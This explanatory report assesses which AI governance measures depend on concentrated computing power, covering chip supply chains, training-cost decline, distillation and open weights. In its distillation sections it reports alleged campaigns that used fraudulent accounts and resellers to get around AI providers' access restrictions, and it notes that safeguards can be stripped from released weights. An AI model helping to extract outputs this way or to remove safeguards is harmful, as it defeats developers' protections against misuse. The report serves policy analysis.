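# Which AI governance measures depend on concentrated computing power and which survive its spread

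## Why computing power became a point of control

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company policies and institutions that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Part of it works through computing power, or compute, which is the processing capacity needed to build and run AI models. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the chips most useful for AI to Chinese organisations, and several governments have since written rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Such rules suit conditions in which compute is concentrated, meaning that few firms make, own or rent out most advanced AI chips. Other rules do not depend on chips and apply instead to a company, an accident, a product on sale or a particular use, such as screening job applicants.

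The distinction matters because AI capabilities spread to more actors over time, a process called diffusion. This happens in four main ways. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper. A developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). A company can release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter. And a user can get better results from an existing model by using more compute each time it runs (inference-time scaling). Each of these makes a capability less dependent on a large stock of chips, which weakens rules that rely on that dependence.

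### Chips, data centres, training and inference

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A computer repeatedly feeds the network large amounts of data, such as text from the internet, measures how badly the network predicts it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This work consists mostly of adding and multiplying decimal numbers, and each such operation is called a FLOP. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs per second. After training, the developer puts the model to use, a stage called inference, in which each answer takes far less arithmetic than training did.

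AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of these operations at the same time. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design the leading ones, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 on its release in 2022, and a chip of this class draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. A leading model needs thousands of these chips working together, so firms connect them in data centres with their own cooling and power supply. The largest AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that it had 200,000 chips, $7 billion worth of hardware and a power demand of 300 megawatts, equal to that of about 250,000 households.

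Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, is easier for an outsider to detect than running a copy of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that training such a model can take tens of thousands of chips, while a single trained copy may run on a few dozen. Across millions of users, inference takes up a large part of all AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, with research and training taking the rest. But any one user's share is tiny, and running copies of a dangerous model would be small and easy to move, so a regulator would have more trouble finding all of them than finding the industrial-scale facility used for training. Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre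 for the Governance of AI and several universities, base much of their case for regulating development as well as deployment on this difference.

AI developers need large amounts of compute because, so far, more of it has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's size, data and training compute and its average prediction error. These laws are less reliable for predicting when a model will master a particular task, but they gave companies enough confidence to keep spending. The compute used in notable training runs doubled about every six months from 2010, growing some 350 million times over 13 years in the data that Sastry and colleagues used. Over the same period, the compute that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Compute use therefore grew about fourfold a year while the compute per dollar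 grew perhaps 40%, so the cost of these runs rose something like threefold a year. Few organisations can pay for that for long, so companies' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance has grown while that of governments and universities has shrunk.

### What makes compute easier to govern than data or algorithms

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and skilled people put all three together. Sastry and colleagues rate these inputs, and the finished model, on four properties, using judgement rather than measurement.

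| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large AI data centres are easier to detect because they need permits, grid connections and visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its satellite and permit records covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites, by September 2026. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably identify data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, while smaller ones start to look like any other building. Ownership records cover more than satellites do. Epoch AI had traced nearly four-fifths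 of AI chips to a named company, though hundreds of thousands or more could still have no known owner. Satellite images also don't show which programs a data centre is running.

Excludability means that someone can keep others from using a resource. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse to rent it out, and a chip that is busy with one customer's work cannot do another's. By contrast, once a researcher has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A trained model falls between a chip and an algorithm. Its developer can control access by keeping it on private servers, but permanently loses that control if the model is stolen or publicly released.

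Compute is also easier to count than talent, which can't be measured with any precision. Inspectors can count chips, and manufacturers state how fast each type runs, so analysts can express a mixed fleet in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total rated speed. The unit is rough because real performance varies with the task. Analysts can also count the FLOP that went into a model. A chip count measures hardware that a state might control, while legislators can use a FLOP count to decide which models a rule covers without controlling any hardware.

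### Who makes the chips and who holds them

The fourth property is a narrow supply chain, which strengthens the other three. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but send the designs to one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has about 90% of the world's advanced-node fabrication, according to Epoch AI. TSMC buys its most complex machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, from the Dutch company ASML, their only maker. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC joins the memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging.

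Supply is tighter at some of these stages than at others. In 2025 the four big designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of advanced processor production, most of which goes into other products. Packaging and memory therefore probably limited how many AI chips could be made that year, and a supplier's refusal hurts a buyer most where spare capacity is scarcest. Huawei is an example, because US controls have forced the Chinese company to build a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

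Ownership has been getting more concentrated too. Five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. But the companies that own the chips only partly overlap with those that train the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud providers. Median estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI put the world total in operation at roughly 16 million. Much of the rest runs search, advertising and other products, or serves other cloud customers. A regulator with a complete register of chip owners would therefore still not know who was training which models.

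For countries the figures depend on what one counts:

| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022, including chips that China makes (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | about 75% | 15% |
| Compute that companies own, end of 2025 (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026)) | over 70% for five firms alone | just over 5% |

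The last row leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Adding the median to the ownership figure would bring China's share to somewhat over 8%, near the estimate by location. The United States would still lead after any of these corrections.

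A small share of a fast-growing total can still be a large amount. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China's 5% already came to about a million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that a single laboratory with that many could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. No single Chinese company has all of that capacity. Even so, the concentration of computing power is a much better guide to who can build the strongest model next year than to who can match the strongest model from three years ago.

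### Six measures and one test

Six kinds of measure recur in debates over how to govern AI.

- Export controls require a government licence, which the government may refuse, before anyone ships advanced chips or chipmaking machines to certain countries or buyers.
- Know-your-customer (KYC) rules oblige cloud providers to verify who their customers are and who owns them.
- Training-compute thresholds set a number of FLOP above which a model or its developer falls under a legal duty.
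- Incident reporting obliges companies to tell an authority when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.
- Audits have someone other than the developer's own team check a model or a company against stated requirements.
- Technical standards are agreed written specifications for how to build, test or manage AI systems, which laws and contracts can then cite.

One can judge how far a governance measure depends on concentrated computing power by asking whether it uses that concentration to deny access to computing power, to see who is using it, or to sort developers and models for oversight.

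Denying someone compute works when all of the few suppliers who could sell or rent it refuse. It fails if another supplier turns up, or if the capability in question needs so little compute that the person already has enough.

Large-scale computing leaves traces that can show who is doing what, such as a building that draws tens of megawatts, an order for thousands of chips or an unusually big cloud account. Visibility depends on the size of these traces, and a project that fits on a few racks of machines leaves little to notice.

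Sorting means using an amount of compute to decide which developers a rule covers. It doesn't require anyone to withhold chips or monitor data centers, and developers can count their own FLOP. It does depend on concentration, because a compute threshold covers the right few developers only as long as the most capable models are also the ones that took the most compute. If weaker projects exceed the threshold, or dangerous models fall below it, the rule covers the wrong developers even if everyone obeys it.

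As computing power spreads, governments may lose the ability to see who has it before they lose the ability to deny it. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how an international agreement to supervise every AI chip would fare as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. In their scenario, tracking new chips stays feasible because they all come from the same few factories, but finding hidden sites becomes intractable because ever smaller ones matter. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, excludes consumer graphics cards, and assumes controls far stricter than any in force. Under existing controls, the smuggling estimates show that restricted chips already get through.

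A measure that does none of these three things applies instead to an identifiable company, an event that has happened, a product on the market, or a use of a system.

One hypothetical rule requires a licence to buy more than a thousand advanced chips. Another requires any company whose AI system injures a person to report it to an authority within two weeks. The licensing rule depends on concentrated computing power in three ways: the authority can block a purchase because the buyer has no other supplier, it learns from applications who is assembling a large cluster, and the thousand-chip threshold separates laboratories from hobbyists. If dozens of manufacturers in many countries sold comparable chips, and a few hundred were enough for the work that worried the legislators, refused buyers would go elsewhere, the authority would receive no applications from them, and the people of concern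 would stay under the threshold. The rule would then have little effect, even if it remained law.

The duty to report harm applies regardless of how much computing power an AI system uses. A hospital whose diagnostic software harms a patient has the same obligation whether the model needed a warehouse of processors or a single machine. The spread of computing power makes the duty harder to administer, because more companies run AI systems and some harm will come from people who run a downloaded model at home and will never file a report. The difficulty is finding the person responsible, and controlling the supply of chips is only one possible way to address it.

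Real laws often mix the two. If a legislature wrote the same reporting duty but confined it to developers whose models took more than a certain number of FLOP to train, the duty would still concern an event, but compute would determine who owed it. As capability spread, the duty could remain in force but apply to no one. The test therefore has to be applied separately to what a measure obliges someone to do, whom it obliges, and how anyone would find out about a breach.

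## How falling training costs spread a capability

A licence requirement for purchases of more than a thousand chips only restrains projects that need more than a thousand chips, and the number a given project needs keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) starts from examples like this and presents a simple model of who gains when training gets cheaper.

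### What a training dollar buys

Compute efficiency is the relation between the money a developer spends on training compute and the performance of the resulting model. It combines hardware price-performance, which determines how many FLOP a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency, which determines how much performance the developer gets from those FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency rises when researchers find a better network design, clean up the training data or better balance the amount of data against the number of parameters.

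Gains from better chips and better algorithms multiply. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the chip performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. If better algorithms also cut the FLOP needed for a given result to a third each year, the cost of that result would fall by a factor of 1.49 × 3, or about 4.5, every year. Algorithms, which governments find harder to control than chips, would account for most of that decline.

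### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe a curve on which model performance rises with spending on training compute. Improvements in compute efficiency shift the whole curve. Measured horizontally, the shift is the access effect, which means that any given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more actors can afford it. Measured vertically, it is the performance effect, which means that any given budget buys higher performance. The performance effect benefits everyone who trains models, including the developers already in the lead.

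The model has three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, can spend a lot but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, small collaborations and academic researchers.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the three have budgets of 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, a capability X initially requires 10^26 FLOP, and better algorithms cut every requirement tenfold each period.

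- At the start, only the large investor can train a model with capability X.
- After one period X takes 10^25 FLOP, and the secondary actor reaches it. The large investor's unchanged budget now achieves what would have taken 10^27 FLOP at the start, enough for a stronger capability Y.
- After two periods the compute-limited actor reaches X and the secondary actor reaches Y. The large investor is working at a level that would originally have taken 10^28 FLOP.

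Large investors find new capabilities first because they reach the highest performance at any given level of algorithmic progress. Some abilities, such as three-digit addition in language models, improve sharply with a small increase in compute, and when a useful ability emerges this way, the leaders may be the only ones who have it for a while. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time before poorer groups can reproduce a new capability the "critical period" and expect it to be short. A leader can't extend this period indefinitely by keeping its model private, because other groups train their own.

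Leading developers do not always find a dangerous capability first. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues note that such specialised biological models could help someone develop a weapon with far less compute than the largest models need. A leading developer may also release a model with a dangerous capability that nobody has noticed yet.

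The leaders' advantage depends on performance having room to improve. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved them little since. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. It can be technical, when a model has learned all it can from its training data, or practical, as with a voice assistant that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands. Near a ceiling, the performance effect shrinks while the access effect continues, so smaller actors close the gap. A harmful capability could have a practical ceiling too. Once a model gives reliable instructions for a dangerous procedure, a better model may add little to the danger, and anyone who later reaches that level could do about as much harm as the leader could. The leader could still run more copies of its model, which might help it defend others.

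### Which of the model's assumptions still hold

Pilz and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions: every actor's budget stays constant, everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements, and actors have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. They discuss the limits of all three, and none of the assumptions holds for the industry in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023. Larger budgets let leaders advance the frontier faster than better algorithms alone would, and they let followers reach an old capability sooner.

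Developers' access to efficient training methods is closer to equal than exclusive, though some get the methods later. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to estimate how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, was associated with its training compute, release date and developer. By their estimate, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimates for individual companies are uncertain, and those for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can't be reliably distinguished from the estimate for small developers. The estimates also include any efficiency a company gained by training on a stronger model's outputs.

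Private methods also leak. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories had reasoning models within months.

The assumption that actors have only their own models is the most clearly wrong. Paid access, open weights and distillation can all spread a capability well before training costs fall far enough for more actors to develop it themselves.

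### How fast the compute requirement falls

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3x a year, meaning that the FLOP needed for a given performance fall to about a third every year. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a yearly factor of 2.7, with an interval from about 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and not post-training, in which developers refine the model for particular skills.

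In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Ho acknowledges a weakness in the 2024 model, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

A newer estimate of about 6x a year comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model, and then related that score to training compute with a simple equation:

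C = k × ln(F) + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is the capability score, F is the training FLOP, k is how much extra compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Estimating k requires models that differ only in size, so the estimate uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which Meta trained in several sizes with one recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability score falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

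The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The central estimates are 5x and 4x a year for the first two Llama generations and 20x for Llama 3.1, and the plausible range across all three is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues doubt the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

The highest figures come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher used a more direct method. For each of several scores on an index that averages ten tests, he listed the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the scores was 16x a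 year, and a weighted average was about 60x.

Some of these lines run through only two or three models, and the individual results range from 2x to 30,000x a year. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the 2025 study, objected that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16x and a weighted average of 44x, and Shah accepted that correction. Shah called the method unreliable mainly because its results varied so widely and seemed very sensitive to choices that should not matter much. He also thought the figures overstated catch-up progress, partly because developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to do well on tests. Both still thought 3x was too low for this kind of progress. Overall, Scher expected 20x a year, with an 80% interval from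 2x to 200x, and Shah's forecast for one test case worked out at about 13x.

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly someone can match a result that already exists. This is easier than leading, because the follower knows the result is possible and can often use the stronger model to produce training data. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure progress in algorithms alone, so they tried to exclude models that learned from a stronger one. Scher's period also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which get part of their performance from extra compute at the time of use. His method does not count that compute, so some of the apparent saving is compute that has moved from training to use.

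Two studies that try to isolate shared progress arrive at estimates near the old figure. Mertens and colleagues found that shared advances multiplied the value of each FLOP by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5x a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, covers the price of running models rather than training them. It found that the price of a given test performance fell 5x to 10x a year, with algorithms contributing about 3x. These numbers are consistent with common methods improving about threefold a year and followers gaining the rest from private techniques, better data and other companies' models, though this would be hard to prove. Ho's best guess for all training is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

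The compute needed for a given result may also fall faster for large developers than for small ones, which a single yearly rate would not show. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If such gains keep growing with scale, a new method helps the largest developers most, and poorer ones catch up more slowly than the average suggests. But these were tiny training runs, and nobody has repeated the comparison near the frontier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers facing a lasting shortage of compute might put more effort into methods that work well in small runs.

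### When a fixed capability stops being scarce

With a yearly rate one can estimate how long a capability will stay out of reach. Let C0 be the FLOP that the capability needs today, C1 the FLOP that some less well-funded actor can afford, and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years the requirement is C0/g^t. Setting this equal to C1 and solving for t gives:

t = ln(C0/C1) / ln(g)

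Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP of training today and an actor can afford 10^24. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The actor's 10^24 is slightly more than the Chinese company Alibaba used for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model it released in 2025.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | The same, if the actor also buys better chips each year | Extra years if the actor has ten times less compute |
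|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 16x | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 60x | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The third column assumes a fixed budget in dollars and chips that improve by 49% a year. The last column applies to the second column and shows how little time a government gains by restricting an actor's compute. Cutting the supply tenfold delays the actor by about two years at the slowest rate in the table and about seven months at the fastest. Each further tenfold cut adds the same delay but is presumably harder to enforce.

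Ho's range of 2x to 50x would put the date in the example anywhere from 1.2 to 6.6 years away. Progress also comes in jumps as people find new methods, so a capability could become affordable well before or after the calculated date. The 16x and 60x figures apply to an actor who can learn from stronger models, and are probably too fast for one who can't. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governance through compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

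Falling training costs don't narrow the relative gap between two developers who benefit from them equally. Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^24, and each gets 6x more from the same budget every year. After 2.6 years the follower can train a model with the capability the leader had at the start. By then the leader's budget achieves what would once have taken 10^28 FLOP, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of 100.

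Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold in little more than two years, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. But at the top of the range, higher training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance, and the best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start. Much of the compute data for closed models comes from outside estimates, but the main result held when they excluded the least certain ones.

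Followers have stayed behind in practice, though not by much. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The formula gives a similar figure if budgets grow. If its budget grows fivefold and algorithms improve sixfold each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a given model after about eight months.

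Such a lead is more useful in some fields than in others. A company with the best model may be able to find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that the same holds in biology, where even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one. Control over a fixed capability ends as training gets cheaper, but the largest developers may keep their relative lead for as long as extra compute still produces better models.

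## How distillation and open weights copy a capability

The waiting times above apply to a developer that trains its model without using anyone else's. Distillation and open weights can both shorten the wait.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation usually starts with a model that the developer has already pre-trained, called the student. The developer writes or collects questions and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, often through its owner's paid API. After discarding the poor answers, the developer trains the student on the remaining questions and answers, adjusting its parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce each word of the teacher's answers.

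In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described further training Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a small set of answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. Reuters found the paper while reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company and government documents. It published the review in November 2026, and The Straits Times carried it as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was saving money, because a team pays once for a difficult answer and can then reuse it in training.

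A student model trained only on the answers to hard problems learns little about how to solve new ones. Developers who use distillation therefore especially want the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer, and some American companies now hide or summarise those steps.

A teacher model can also write tasks for the student model and score its attempts. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times and its developer reinforces whatever led to the better attempts. This requires a large supply of tasks and a way to score the results. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude for this kind of scoring.

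Training a student model on a teacher's saved answers takes little compute compared with pre-training. A rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Pre-training a student with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it on 16 million saved answers of 2,000 tokens each would add about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a fifth of one per cent. The teacher's owner supplies the compute that produces the answers.

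Reinforcement learning takes much more computing power, because the student has to generate all its own attempts. Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting advanced chips, because distilling at scale requires them. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, and for pre-training a student good enough to benefit from distillation, than for the copying itself.

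### What the student does and does not learn

Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips, as the Reuters review noted. It transfers selected skills to a student model, whose own pre-training largely limits what it can gain. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that losing access to American models' outputs mainly affects post-training and the intermediate releases that come from it, while losing compute affects the large pre-training runs behind a new flagship.

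Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes the broader claim that a student model that acquires reasoning ability may improve in areas its developer never asked about, because reasoning helps with nearly every task. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help someone reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects. It did not describe the experiments, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is.

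Distillation does not reliably copy the teacher's safeguards. A set of answers about mathematics and programming contains few examples of a model refusing a dangerous request, and a commercial model's filters and account bans operate only on its owner's servers. The student's developer can choose to add its own safeguards, but anyone who later gets the weights can try to remove them.

### The accusations and the evidence behind them

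Chinese authors' own papers show that researchers and companies in China train models on the outputs of American models. The allegations of fraud, and most of the figures for its scale, come from American companies and officials.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies used resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts. It based the attributions on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within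 24 hours.

By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and given counts for five. The averages in the last column are simple divisions that treat May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
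| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, and DeepSeek's campaign was more intense than Moonshot's although its total is smaller. They also don't measure how much training data each company obtained. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as their own models' output, and kept at least some for training. If so, part of the traffic served those customers. There are no counts for the remaining two companies, but Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from outside vendors and that MiniMax ran a reselling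 service through a shell company.

Only Anthropic can see the account data behind these figures, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But other American developers have reported similar activity. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and get around its access restrictions, and Google described attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

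The US government has gone further than the companies in its accusations. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers in a joint advisory, described in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They listed 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly distilled, including Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced model on general sale at the time. Anthropic itself described only one attempt on Fable that month, by Zhipu, which gave up and turned to models with weaker safeguards. The agencies also judged that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government aware[ness]", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*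 (2026). The Chinese government documents in the Reuters review encourage distillation for industrial uses but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reported that the Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander". When Chinese officials met US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no commitments, a US official told Reuters. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the model's design. American developers face a related complaint at home, where authors, artists and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

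### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Members of Congress have largely taken the first view. The House Select Committee on China produced its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) with the House Homeland Security Committee and published it on 20 November. One of its five findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees drew on the agencies' September advisory and on classified briefings, so their conclusion is only partly independent of the advisory. In the same finding, they also blame American firms for supplying Chinese developers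 with training data, a business transaction that does not involve fake accounts.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks Washington overrates distillation. He argues that DeepSeek's R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its own method of having many AI agents work together. He thinks stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not halt it. Just Security's article argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one distillation campaign improved a model. The model's test scores don't show how it would have performed without distillation.

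The events of late 2026 were closer to a test, because American companies had strengthened their defences. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times its size. A new US rule on overseas data centres also took effect that month, and the source expected the rule to delay GLM-5.5 further.

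This evidence is thin, but it fits Fedasiuk's view better than the claim that distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress. The companies kept releasing models after access became harder. Distillation probably helped them reproduce reasoning and coding skills sooner, perhaps by months, and made little difference to whether they could pre-train a large model.

### What a release of weights makes irreversible

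DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu all publish weights, so a skill distilled from a closed American model can end up in a file that anyone can download. Anthropic can ban an account, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer. A developer that has published weights can delete its download page or put stricter terms on the next version, but existing copies keep working without any connection to its servers.

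People also adapt the copies to new jobs by fine-tuning them, which means training them briefly on a chosen set of examples. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The House committees point out that a model can be renamed and built into one product after another with no notice of where it came from, and that tracing these modified versions is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models. The committees estimate that replacing a model can take months of work, and a company can plan to do so only if it knows which model it is running.

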